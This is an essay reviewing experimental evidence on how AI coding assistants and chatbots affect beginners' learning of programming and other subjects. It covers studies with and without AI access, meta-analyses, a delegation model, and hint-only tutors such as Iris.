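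Mawhorter's estimate that AI would help students only from the final year, if at all, already looks dated. He relied partly on the 2025 experiment in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI, and according to *(Im)Paired Programming*, the researchers who ran it have since recognised flaws such as selection bias. But he was estimating whether students could finish a harder project with AI, and explicitly set aside how much they would learn. Even if his estimate is wrong, he could still be right that beginners should write their own code.

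Forecasts of programmers' future work are too uncertain to plan a degree around with much confidence. Learning to read code takes some months, which are lost if the student never needs the skill, but a student who can't read code may be unemployable if companies still want human reviewers. That favours teaching the skill for now, but it doesn't justify spending a whole course on it. Time spent on syntax leaves less for deciding what a program should do, dividing it into parts and testing it, which is closer to the work that people still do.

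### Courses that use AI from the first week

Some teachers have redesigned the first programming course for this reason. Leo Porter of the University of California San Diego and Daniel Zingaro of the University of Toronto Mississauga wrote a textbook that teaches Python with Copilot, and helped develop a course that introduces the assistant in week one. The course spends less time on syntax and writing code from scratch, according to *CS1-LLM* (Vadaparty, Padala and colleagues, 2024). Students practise explaining code, testing it and breaking large problems into functions small enough for a model to write. They also build open-ended projects larger than beginners usually attempt.

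Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes*, put seven questions from an older international study into the supervised final exam, none of which involved writing a program. Up to 535 students answered each question. They traced code about as well as the international average for courses without AI, and did 11% better at explaining in plain English what a loop was for. But the study had no control group, and students at a selective university might have beaten the average after an ordinary course, so an average result in tracing could still mean they learned less than they would have without AI.

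The researchers also asked students how they felt about working with Copilot. About a quarter wrote that they relied on it too much, and about one in seven wrote that it got in the way of learning the course material and the fundamentals. A few wanted it introduced later, including one who wrote, "I know people who can't code because of co-pilot." Vadaparty and colleagues suspect that some of this unease came from having to take exams without Copilot and from a belief that professionals rarely use it. They leave open whether students should write more code themselves early in the term and gradually let the model take over.

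Their course was less permissive than its reputation suggests. Teachers encouraged students to do most homework problems without Copilot but let them use it if they got stuck, and about half of the grade came from exam questions that students had to answer without AI. Students therefore had a strong reason to learn to program without it, and they might have learned less in a course with the same tools but no such exams.

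## Experiments that gave AI to some programmers and withheld it from others

The Copilot course in San Diego had no control group. Other researchers have given AI to some participants, withheld it from others and then tested everyone without it. Two teams that taught complete beginners this way found no overall loss of learning. Two experiments published in 2026, one with experienced programmers and one with first-year university students, found large losses.

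### Children learning Python with Codex

In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues taught Python to 69 children and teenagers aged 10 to 17 who had never written code as text. They began with a session in Scratch, a language in which children build programs by snapping blocks together, and took a test on it. Over the next seven sessions they worked through 45 exercises on topics such as variables, conditions, loops and lists. For 33 learners, the editor included Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned a typed request into code. The other 36 wrote all their code themselves. Both groups had beginners' documentation and feedback from remote instructors.

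Learners with Codex scored 80% on the exercises, compared with 44% for those without it, and took three and a half minutes per exercise instead of six. They submitted Codex's code unchanged in half of the exercises for which they used it.

The researchers took Codex away for the final tests, which they gave a day after the training and again a week later.

| Unaided test | Average score, trained with Codex | Average score, trained without |
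|---|---|---|
| Writing code, after a day | 61% | 63% |
| Changing existing code, after a day | 60% | 59% |
| Multiple choice, after a day | 49% | 42% |
| Writing code, a week later | 59% | 50% |
| Changing existing code, a week later | 48% | 35% |
| Multiple choice, a week later | 44% | 35% |

None of the six differences is statistically significant, so each could be due to chance. Still, a supporter of a ban would have expected the Codex group to do clearly worse, since its members were beginners who had let Codex write much of their code.

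After each exercise, however, every learner received a working solution and had to change it by hand, without Codex. This is much like the sequence learning theorists recommend, a worked example followed by a similar problem. A student at home who pastes in a generated function and moves on to the next exercise skips the second step. The experiment is therefore better evidence about lessons built around generated code than about unrestricted access to a chatbot.

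Motivation may also explain part of the Codex group's advantage on the test after a week. Learners trained without Codex skipped 33% of the tasks that involved writing or changing code, compared with 14% in the Codex group, and skipped tasks scored zero. The Codex group had also said they were more eager to continue learning to program. If AI mainly kept children from getting discouraged, that would be a real benefit, but a different one from teaching them more Python.

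Most of the learners who gained from Codex had already done well on the Scratch test. The weaker half did about equally well with and without it. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that the stronger half already understood ideas such as loops from Scratch, and learned from the generated code how to express them in Python.

### A Python lesson with and without copy and paste

In 2024, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, from the universities of Cologne and Rotterdam, ran two laboratory experiments with students, most of whom had never used Python (*AI Meets the Classroom*). The students took a 45-minute lesson in 24 parts, each with an explanation, an example and an exercise. A randomly chosen half could also ask a chatbot running GPT-3.5, which could solve every exercise. All the students took a 20-question programming test without AI before and after the lesson, and earned one euro for each correct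 answer on the second test.

The first experiment had 107 participants and the second had 69. During the first, the researchers noticed that the laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting, so students had to retype anything they wanted to give the chatbot or take from it. They allowed copying and pasting in the second experiment, which was otherwise identical in design.

| Group | Exercises solved in the lesson | Test before | Test after | Gain |
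|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, paste blocked | 15.1 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| AI, paste blocked | 16.3 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| No AI, paste allowed | 14.3 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| AI, paste allowed | 18.0 | 3.7 | 8.8 | 5.0 |

In both experiments, the students with AI started slightly ahead and gained slightly more, but the difference in gains was not significant. Access to a chatbot that would do the exercises on request did not clearly help or harm them over a single lesson.

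Students who could copy and paste sent an average of 7.7 messages, compared with 4.5 for those who could not, and the share asking for a solution was 64% instead of 42%. In the second experiment, 42% of those requests came from students who had not tried the exercise. The number of requests for explanations stayed about the same. Students apparently preferred having the work done for them and did it themselves mainly when handing it over was inconvenient. This supports the worry that beginners will not stick to the useful kinds of help.

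Lehmann and colleagues argue that delegation had two effects that cancelled each other out. Among the students with AI, those who could paste completed 1.7 more exercises, after adjustment for background. But among students who had completed the same number of exercises, those who could paste answered 1.4 fewer test questions correctly. Each request for a solution was associated with 0.31 fewer correct answers, and each request for an explanation with 0.25 more.

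That comparison is less reliable than the overall result, because the chatbot changed how many exercises students completed. Suppose two students both finish 18 exercises, one alone and the other by pasting answers. The student who worked alone is probably the better programmer and might have scored higher even if pasting did no harm. The first test corrects for some of this difference, but probably not all. Without the adjustment for progress, asking for explanations made no difference to the final score.

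Here too, the benefit of AI depended on prior knowledge. Among students who had scored above the median on the first test, those with access to AI got about two and a half more answers right on the second test than those without it. Access did not help students who had scored below the median. Together with the Scratch result, this gives some support to the idea of a milestone, since AI helped most when people already knew something. But it is a weak reason to forbid AI before the milestone, because the weaker students did not end up with lower scores overall.

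Students with AI also overestimated their progress. On a five-point scale, they rated their learning about a third of a point higher than students without AI who had improved by the same amount.

Lehmann and colleagues did find harm over a longer period, in 2023 homework from 113 students in two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university. They could not see who used ChatGPT, so they measured how closely each answer resembled 50 of ChatGPT's solutions to the same question. To separate the tool's effect from the students' ability, they used ChatGPT's outages, which cut off access for whoever happened to be working at the time. They estimated that submitting an answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered the grade on every later question by 6 points out of 100.

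The direction of this result is more believable than its size. At the same rate, ten copied answers would lower the grade on every later question by 60 points, which is hard to reconcile with an average homework grade of 95. Beginners' short programs also tend to look alike, so it is hard to tell which were copied. And the later questions were also homework, which students could do with ChatGPT, so the grades don't show what they could do unaided.

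### Experienced programmers learning a new library

The experiment that people cite most readily for a ban did not involve beginners. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). All had used Python for more than a year and wrote it at least weekly, but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as waiting for one download while starting another. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that ticks while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. All had instructions and could search the web. Half could also use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write correct solutions to both tasks.

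Immediately afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, an effect size of 0.74. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17 percentage points, and the summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% and 67%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points. The effect is large either way, and the finding runs against the interests of Anthropic, which sells coding assistants.

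AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. All 26 of them completed the second task, as did 22 of the 26 people without AI. The quiz covered concepts, reading code and debugging, and the gap in scores was widest in debugging. While working, the typical participant without AI had run into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling certain functions without the word `await`, which triggers a Python warning. The quiz asked when `await` is needed. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned to debug by fixing such mistakes, which is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from access to AI.

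Only four of the experiment's 52 participants had three years of coding experience or less, and 29 had at least seven years, so a ban for beginners would not cover them. Reports of the experiment often misdescribe the participants. Anthropic called them "mostly junior", InfoQ (2026) wrote of "mostly junior engineers", and DevClass' *Anthropic research* (2026) of "mainly junior software engineers".

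The result may still carry over to beginners. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so even experienced Python programmers learned less about Trio when they had AI. Beginners who delegate to AI have even less background for understanding the code it returns. But beginners also get stuck more often, so they may gain more from an assistant that helps them continue. The study included only four people with up to three years of experience, too few to settle this.

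### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six groups according to how they worked.

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had AI find faults or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
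| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as the group without AI, which fits the case for banning code generation while allowing explanations. The two who generated code and then studied it averaged 86%. That fits a more permissive rule that lets students generate code if they then study it, but an average of two people is weak evidence.

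These comparisons don't show that one way of working caused a better score, because the programmers chose how they worked. Someone who is curious about Trio will ask more questions about it and will probably also remember more. The people who kept asking the assistant to repair or check their code had the lowest score, 24%, and took the longest. Perhaps relying on AI for debugging stopped them from learning, or perhaps they were the most confused to begin with and asked for repairs because nothing worked. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to each way of working at random.

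The setting may have encouraged delegation too. Participants received a flat fee of 150 dollars, were told to work as fast as they could, and did not need Trio afterwards. One AI user wrote, "I feel like I got lazy", and several wished they had paid more attention to the library. Students with a homework deadline may be in a similar position, but someone who has chosen to learn a skill has more reason to slow down.

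### Whether faster work makes up for learning less

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a problem when they hand it to a model. But he disputes the finding that AI saved no time, because many of the AI users retyped the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. He calculates that the remaining AI users were 25% faster than the programmers without AI.

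Shen and Tamkin's figures partly support Goedecke. Nine AI users retyped the code, nine pasted it, four did some of each and four mostly wrote their own. Those who pasted were the fastest, and those who retyped took about as long as people without AI. But leaving slow people out of only one group will always make that group look faster, so the 25% is not a fair estimate of the time AI saves. Goedecke is probably right that AI would save more time in ordinary work, where few people retype anything. The retyping does not affect the learning result, since people who retyped scored about the same on the quiz as people who pasted. This suggests that a rule requiring students to type everything themselves will achieve little if they are retyping a chatbot's answer.

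Goedecke also objects that GPT-4o was already dated. A better model might have given better explanations to the people who asked for them, but it could not have left the delegators with less to do, because GPT-4o could already write complete solutions to both tasks.

Goedecke's most interesting argument is that a programmer who learns less from each task but finishes more of them may learn more overall. In his example, AI users learn 75% as much per task, which is roughly the ratio between the quiz scores of 50% and 67%. To break even, they would have to complete a third more tasks in the same time, which means spending a quarter less time on each. The saving in the experiment was about two minutes out of 25, enough for less than a tenth more tasks.

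The second Python experiment in Cologne comes closest to testing this argument. Students who could paste solved nearly four more exercises in 45 minutes than students without AI, and they learned no less. This supports Goedecke, but everyone in the experiment had to stay for the full 45 minutes. A course usually sets a fixed number of exercises, and a student who finishes them in half the time can stop. Extra speed helps beginners learn only if they spend the time saved on more programming.

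### First-year students, two days later

Bergh and Vassar (2026, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*) ran an experiment at the University of New South Wales in Sydney that was designed to resemble ordinary homework. The participants were 59 computer science students who were taking the first course of their degree or had recently finished it, and the analysis covers 55 of them. Each student had 30 minutes to complete three unfinished functions in the programming language C. One group could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5, and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off.

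| Measure | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Memory test straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Same memory test two days later | 39% | 52% |
| Time spent on the tasks | 16 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Share of the code that students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The differences on the memory test, 0.71 SD straight afterwards and 0.77 SD two days later, are about as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found. The students with ChatGPT had learned less while they worked, and both groups forgot very little over those two days, so the gap barely changed. But the second test repeated the first one's questions, so taking the first may have helped both groups remember the answers.

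The test had ten open questions, some about general programming concepts and others about details of the tasks and the student's own solution. The first asked for a line of code from the solution. Right after the tasks, 85% of the students who had used Google could give one accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used ChatGPT. This question tests memory more than programming. A student who pasted in a function never typed its lines, so failing to recall one is weak evidence of whether that student could write the function the next day. A new exercise without any tools would have measured this directly, as the tests in the Codex and Cologne experiments did.

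Students with ChatGPT also spent a third less time on the work, and that alone may explain why they remembered less. Bergh and Vassar chose not to correct for this because the tool itself caused the difference in time. If the shorter time was the problem, setting more exercises might be enough, but if students remembered less because they did less of the thinking, they would need to do that thinking themselves.

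Of the 29 students with ChatGPT, fifteen pasted in the task and accepted the solution, while fourteen wrote their own code and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. The researchers had not planned to compare the two approaches and give only combined scores. The results would support a ban on generating code if most of the loss came from the fifteen who pasted, but a stricter rule would make more sense if the other fourteen lost just as much.

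One student tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor, asking for questions and hints instead of solutions. The conversation kept returning to the same points, and the student ran out of time before finishing the second task. This is only one case, but it suggests that a general chatbot may teach poorly even when a student is trying to learn from it.

### Why the test conditions change the answer

In the New South Wales experiment, ChatGPT raised scores by 20 percentage points on one test and lowered them by 12 on another. Children who used Codex did far better than the others on the exercises but were level with them the day after training. Scores earned with AI partly reflect the tool, so only tests taken without it show what a beginner has learned.

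*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) took a weighted average of the effects found in ten studies of learning to program, with 1,069 participants in total. Some of these studies let the AI group keep its tools in the final exam and others did not, which explains most of an otherwise puzzling average.

| Studies included | Average effect of AI | 95% confidence interval |
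|---|---|---|
| All ten | +0.14 SD | −0.18 to +0.47 |
| Seven with an unaided exam | −0.06 SD | −0.36 to +0.24 |
| Three that allowed AI in the exam | +0.76 SD | +0.24 to +1.28 |

Only the last of these effects is statistically significant. The overall figure of 0.14 combines studies that allowed AI in the exam with studies that didn't, which measure different things, so it depends on how many of each were run. If more studies had allowed AI in the exam, the average would have been higher even though no one had learned more. The −0.06 from exams taken without AI is the relevant figure for deciding on a ban.

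That figure is close to zero, but it does not show that AI makes no difference. The confidence interval, which is the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a loss of 0.36 SD to a gain of 0.24 SD. By the standards of educational trials, a loss that large would be a serious harm and a gain that large would be a considerable benefit. The individual studies also disagreed far more than chance would explain.

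Maier and colleagues rated six of the ten studies as having a high or critical risk of bias, including all three that allowed AI in the exam. Several did not assign students at random, and many did not control how much the students with AI used it. Six studied university students and the rest mainly schoolchildren. The ten include the children's experiment with Codex but not the Cologne experiments.

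The search for studies ended on December 5, 2025, so it also missed the two experiments from 2026. Both found losses of more than 0.7 SD on unaided tests, and including them would probably lower the average. But one tested experienced programmers, and the other tested memory of the tasks more than the ability to program, so these losses are weaker evidence about beginners than their size suggests.

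Maier and colleagues conclude that banning these tools is "neither realistic nor desirable" because professionals now use them so widely. That judgment concerns future jobs and enforcement, and their averages neither support nor contradict it. The averages do give teachers good reason to distrust any report of improved learning based on marks earned with AI.

### Semesters and coding agents

Most of the individual experiments lasted only hours. The Cologne students had AI for 45 minutes, the Trio programmers for at most 35 and the Sydney students for at most 30. Only the children trained with it over several sessions, and they took their last test about a week after the training ended. None of these experiments followed participants long enough to show what happens to small losses over a degree. The losses could add up as students who never learned loops properly start on topics that depend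 on them, or disappear once later courses make everyone practise the same skills again.

Three of the ten studies in the meta-analysis lasted more than ten weeks, and one of those allowed AI in the exam while the other two did not. Maier and colleagues found no sign that longer studies gave different results, but with so few studies to compare, they could easily have missed a real difference.

The tools were also older and less capable than those students have now. All four teams used models that wrote code on request, and in the three that used a chatbot, participants had to move the code into their program themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with coding agents, since writing a question for a chatbot requires some thought about the problem. Some of their participants spent several minutes rereading the instructions and rewording a single question. In Sydney, three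 students with ChatGPT finished the hardest task in under a minute, and such speed could become normal with an agent.

*(Im)Paired Programming* did test a coding agent, but only on one small game, and it did not follow beginners through a first course either. The best clue to how beginners would behave with agents may be the accident in Cologne, where having to retype text made students ask for far fewer solutions. With an agent, students don't even need to paste. Teachers who want students to delegate less could make copying harder, for example by disabling paste in the course's own editor, although in Cologne this changed what students asked for without raising their final scores.

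## Trials of AI access in other subjects

A trial in Turkish mathematics classes had nearly a thousand participants, almost as many as the ten programming studies that Maier and colleagues combined. A study of Chinese schools covered 26,811 pupils over 30 months. Studies this large can detect smaller effects than the programming experiments could, and some follow learners for much longer. How useful they are to a programming teacher depends on how closely the learners' tasks resemble writing code.

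### Mathematics classes in Turkey

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared three groups of secondary pupils practising mathematics. One group used a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, running GPT-4. A second used a version with safeguards. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the lead researchers' business school, teachers had contributed to this version, which gave hints instead of answers. The third group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. The trial ran for four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, in about fifty classes at one large school, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils then took an exam without AI.

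| Group | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% better | 17% worse (−0.19 SD) |
| GPT-4 giving hints | 127% better | About the same (−0.01 SD) |

Contractor and Reyes calculated the SD figures to compare these results with their own. The 17% loss was smaller than it sounds, at about 5 points out of 100, because pupils without AI averaged only about 30 on the exam. Still, a loss of 0.19 SD is close to what counts as large in an educational trial, and it came from a few lessons.

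Hints prevented the harm. Pupils who had them solved more than twice as many practice problems as those working alone, but KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that they did no better on the test.

Solving a mathematics problem is much like writing a short function, because in both the learner has to choose the steps and carry them out correctly. The trial is therefore some of the best evidence from outside programming for keeping an ordinary chatbot away from beginners' exercises, but it gives much less support to a ban that also covers hints.

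### Homework in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) is an observational study, not a randomised trial, of what pupils do with AI when they choose the tools themselves. In June 2025, pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county in central China reported when they had first used AI. The researchers matched these dates with school records and compared changes in pupils' results after they started using AI with changes over the same months among pupils who never used it. This method, difference-in-differences, gives the effect of AI if both groups' results would otherwise have changed in the same way. The two groups had almost identical results before the first group started using AI.

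Within about six months of starting, AI users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The effect on entrance exams, which cover several years of material, took two years to develop fully and reached 24% for senior high school and 18% for university.

Most of the loss occurred among the pupils who finished their homework fastest. Pupils without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Of those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished in under 50 minutes, and they got high homework marks but poor exam results. AI users who took between 50 and 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long. Strömberg and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove that spending less time on homework caused the loss, because the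 AI users who spent longer may have had stricter parents or known better how to study with AI.

*The 50 Percent Problem* disputes a widely read interpretation that AI is harmless to anyone who spends enough time on the work, arguing that hardly anyone does. Strömberg told its author that, after five months with AI, only four pupils ever spent more than 65 minutes on an assignment. This is a good argument, but the essay overstates the damage when it concludes that half of all pupils had handed over their homework completely. The researchers' figure applies only to pupils who had used AI for more than five months.

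The size of the effect is hard to believe. A fall of 20% equals 1.4 SD, many times the loss in Turkey. Part of the difference arises because averages over seven to nine subjects vary less than marks in one subject, but the loss in mathematics alone was still 0.84 SD. The homework time that pupils saved was only 5% or 6% of their weekly study time. The researchers suggest that users also delegated other schoolwork and that homework is unusually valuable practice. To rule out coincidences such as illness, they point out that only five pupils without AI had a fall this large within six months. But that rarity also makes it surprising that the average AI user had one. Some pupils may have lost interest in school and turned to AI at the same time, in which case the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of losing interest.

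Even if the true effect is much smaller, the study is relevant because its conditions resemble an ordinary programming course with no rule about AI, in which students do weekly exercises unobserved and take an exam months later. The programming experiments were too short to show a loss that builds up over months. However, these pupils were taking compulsory subjects, and people who have chosen to learn programming may be less inclined to let AI do the work for them. The loss after five months of use also shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, so pupils or their teachers may have been adapting.

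### Giving up sooner

Learners who get used to instant answers may also become less willing to keep trying without them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three online experiments with 1,222 US adults, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Participants worked through a series of problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each fraction problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

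| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the loss. The researchers left out people who couldn't solve at least three of the practice problems, but the AI group could pass that check by copying answers. They dropped 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it, so more weak participants remained among the AI users. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test before the AI became available, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

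In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked it for hints or clarification solved 76%. These two kinds of users had done about equally well on the opening test, but they chose how to use the assistant, so they may have differed in patience from the start.

These adults had learned fractions years earlier, so the test measured recent practice and willingness to try more than new learning. In each experiment, the extra skipping was about half as large as the gap in correct answers. Persistence matters a lot for beginning programmers, who meet an error message every few minutes, but the evidence on it conflicts. The children who had trained with Codex skipped fewer tasks than the others a week later. Liu and colleagues found more skipping, but they tested people minutes after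 taking the assistant away and don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

### Trials that found gains or no loss

In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, undergraduates who had AI scored 7 percentage points higher on the multiple-choice questions in the first unaided test and 4 points higher a week later, though the later difference falls just short of statistical significance. Some of the immediate gain came from cheating, because students with AI were more likely to look things up during the test. Excluding students who later admitted cheating reduces that gain from 0.28 SD to 0.15 SD. Nobody reported cheating on the second test.

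Students who had used AI also wrote better essays without it a week later, by 0.24 SD, so the benefit was not limited to multiple-choice questions. Those who used AI mainly for explanations were 0.34 SD ahead of the group without AI on the first test and 0.24 SD ahead on the second. Those who had AI write for them went from 0.29 SD ahead to 0.24 SD behind, but there were so few of them that the drop could be due to chance.

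*Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) found no overall effect of AI access among 572 students. Contractor and Reyes describe the trial, which took place at the University of Nottingham. Students had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and then practiced for about 20 minutes with ordinary web browsing, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and written advice on using it to learn. On an exam without AI, students with ChatGPT alone scored 0.04 SD above the browsing group, and those who also got the advice scored 0.12 SD below it. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The task is reasonably comparable to a first lesson in Python, because few students know any Esperanto and they have to learn unfamiliar rules and then apply them. The result matches the Cologne experiments, where a chatbot neither clearly helped nor clearly harmed beginners over one lesson.

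Writing a mathematical proof is even more like programming, since one wrong step can make the whole thing fail. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a trial in a course on proofs, where 75 of 153 students got early access to an AI chatbot and AI feedback on homework. Their homework scores were 2.6 points higher than the other students'. On the midterm, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others averaged 71.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The Turkish hint group also scored higher in practice but not on the exam.

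One trial comes close to testing a very short ban. According to Contractor and Reyes's summary, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 students in Berlin study two excerpts from an economics textbook. Students who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher on an unaided exam than those with only the textbook. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor scored only 0.13 SD higher than the textbook group, a difference that could be due to chance. Waiting doesn't seem to have helped, but these students spent the wait reading, whereas supporters of a ban want beginners to try to solve problems.

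### A tutoring gain and a delegation loss

Contractor and Reyes built a model to explain how the same tool can help one student and harm another. A student divides effort between research, meaning reading and searching, and writing. Both produce knowledge. The essay gets better with the effort that goes into writing it and with what the student knows. If every weight in the model equals 1, as in a graph the researchers draw, this becomes:

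knowledge = research + writing

essay quality = writing + knowledge

The student wants both knowledge and a good essay but dislikes effort. In the model, the burden of effort is (research² + writing²) / 2, so each extra unit of research or writing adds more burden than the last. A unit of research is worth 2 because it adds to knowledge and, through knowledge, improves the essay. A unit of writing is worth 3 because it does the same and also improves the essay directly. The student keeps working until the burden of another unit would exceed its worth, which means doing 2 units of research and 3 of writing.

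Now suppose that AI explains the material well enough for each unit of research to produce 1.5 units of knowledge, an illustrative figure. Research is now worth 3, so the student does more of it and learns more from each unit, which is the tutoring gain. If the student also has AI write the essay, their own effort no longer affects its quality. They then work only as much as they want to learn for its own sake, and both kinds of effort fall.

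| | Research | Writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI explains, student writes | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| AI explains and writes | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

The student who delegates ends up knowing less than with no AI at all, even though the explanations were just as good. The student may also delegate even when the AI writes worse essays. In this example, the student's own essay would have a quality of 10.5, but delegating saves so much effort that it becomes attractive once AI can produce an essay with a quality of about 7.4. A student who cares more about learning would delegate only once AI could write a better essay than that.

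In Contractor and Reyes's model, a ban keeps everyone at 5, while open access moves some students up to 7.5 and others down to 3.25. With these invented numbers, the class would learn more under open access if at least about two in five students wrote their own essays. The share needed in a programming course is probably higher, because writing code is much of what beginners are there to learn, so they lose more when they delegate it. Delegating is also more tempting there, because a language model's solution to a first-year exercise will usually earn full marks. Contractor and Reyes designed their model to fit results they already had, so it organises the evidence but does not test it.

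### Why the results differ

Contractor and Reyes calculate that having had access to AI raised students' scores on tests taken without it by an average of 0.19 SD across 14 trials, not counting their own experiment. Maier and colleagues found an average effect of −0.06 SD on unaided programming exams. The trials differ in several ways that could explain such gaps.

| Study | Study time | Test | How people used AI | Effect without AI |
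|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain GPT-4 | Fixed lessons | Mathematics problems | Often as a "crutch" | −0.19 SD |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Pupils' own choice | School exams | 81% of longer-term users rushed homework | −1.4 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fixed number of problems | Fractions | 61% mainly for answers | −0.20 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | Facts and concepts | 9% of users mainly for writing | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD |
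| Franco and colleagues | About 20 minutes of practice | Esperanto | Mixed | +0.04 SD |

Study time explains part of the pattern. Contractor and Reyes' students studied for about 33 minutes with or without AI, because leaving early gained them little. The Chinese pupils and the first-year programmers in Sydney could stop when they finished, as students can with most programming homework. The Sydney programmers spent a third less time when they had ChatGPT, and they remembered less. But the Turkish pupils practised in lessons of fixed length and still did worse, so time can't be the whole explanation.

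The results may also depend on what the test measures. A student who reads a chatbot's explanation of gene editing has learned most of what a multiple-choice test will cover, but nobody learns to solve equations or write loops only by reading about them. On this view, Contractor and Reyes' result applies to the concepts in a programming course, and the Turkish result applies to the exercises. The idea is plausible but has little direct support. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between tasks where students acquired knowledge and tasks where they solved problems.

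Researchers also gave participants different reasons to learn. Contractor and Reyes told students that tests would follow and gave them lottery tickets for correct answers. The Nottingham, Berlin and Cologne researchers also rewarded exam performance, and none of these teams found an overall loss. Liu and colleagues paid a flat sum and found losses. So did Shen and Tamkin, who also told programmers to work as fast as they could. These are only a few very different experiments, but the pattern fits the model, in which students delegate less when they have more to gain from knowing the material. A distant reward may not be enough, though. Most of the Chinese pupils rushed their homework even though they faced exams that would decide which university they could attend.

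The studies differ most clearly in how many people delegated their work to AI. Only 9% of the AI users in Contractor and Reyes' experiment relied on it mainly to write for them, although another 27% used it for both writing and explanation. In the studies by Liu and by Strömberg, most people apparently wanted answers. Easy access to answers probably contributed. The assistant in the fractions experiments had the solutions ready, and Strömberg and colleagues note that the assistant in the Turkish study already had the homework questions. The pupils in Strömberg's study had to learn to use general chatbots, and their exam marks fell gradually over six months instead of at once.

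Students who delegate less to a language model do not necessarily learn more. In Nottingham, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT, but they scored no higher on the exam. Still, a coding assistant that works in the editor, with the exercise already open, is more like the tools in Turkey than the chat window in Contractor and Reyes' laboratory.

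## Trials of hint-only tools and of lessons in using AI

If most of the harm comes from delegating work to AI, a course doesn't have to ban it. The course could give students an AI tutor that offers hints but no solutions, or teach them to ask for explanations instead of code. Researchers have tested both approaches in programming courses, and neither has clearly raised scores on exams taken without AI. A restricted tool may still prevent some harm, but only if students keep using it when ChatGPT is easily available.

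### How a hint-only tutor works

Most hint-only tutors are ordinary language models with extra instructions, which the software sends along with every question. One example is Iris, a tutor at the Technical University of Munich. The paper *Iris* (Bassner, Frankford and Krusche, 2024) quotes the tutor's instructions at length. They tell the model to act as an "excellent tutor" who never replies with code, pseudocode or concrete steps, and to offer "a single subtle clue, a counter-question, or best practice" instead. They also include sample questions with good answers, one of which is a polite refusal to write a whole solution.

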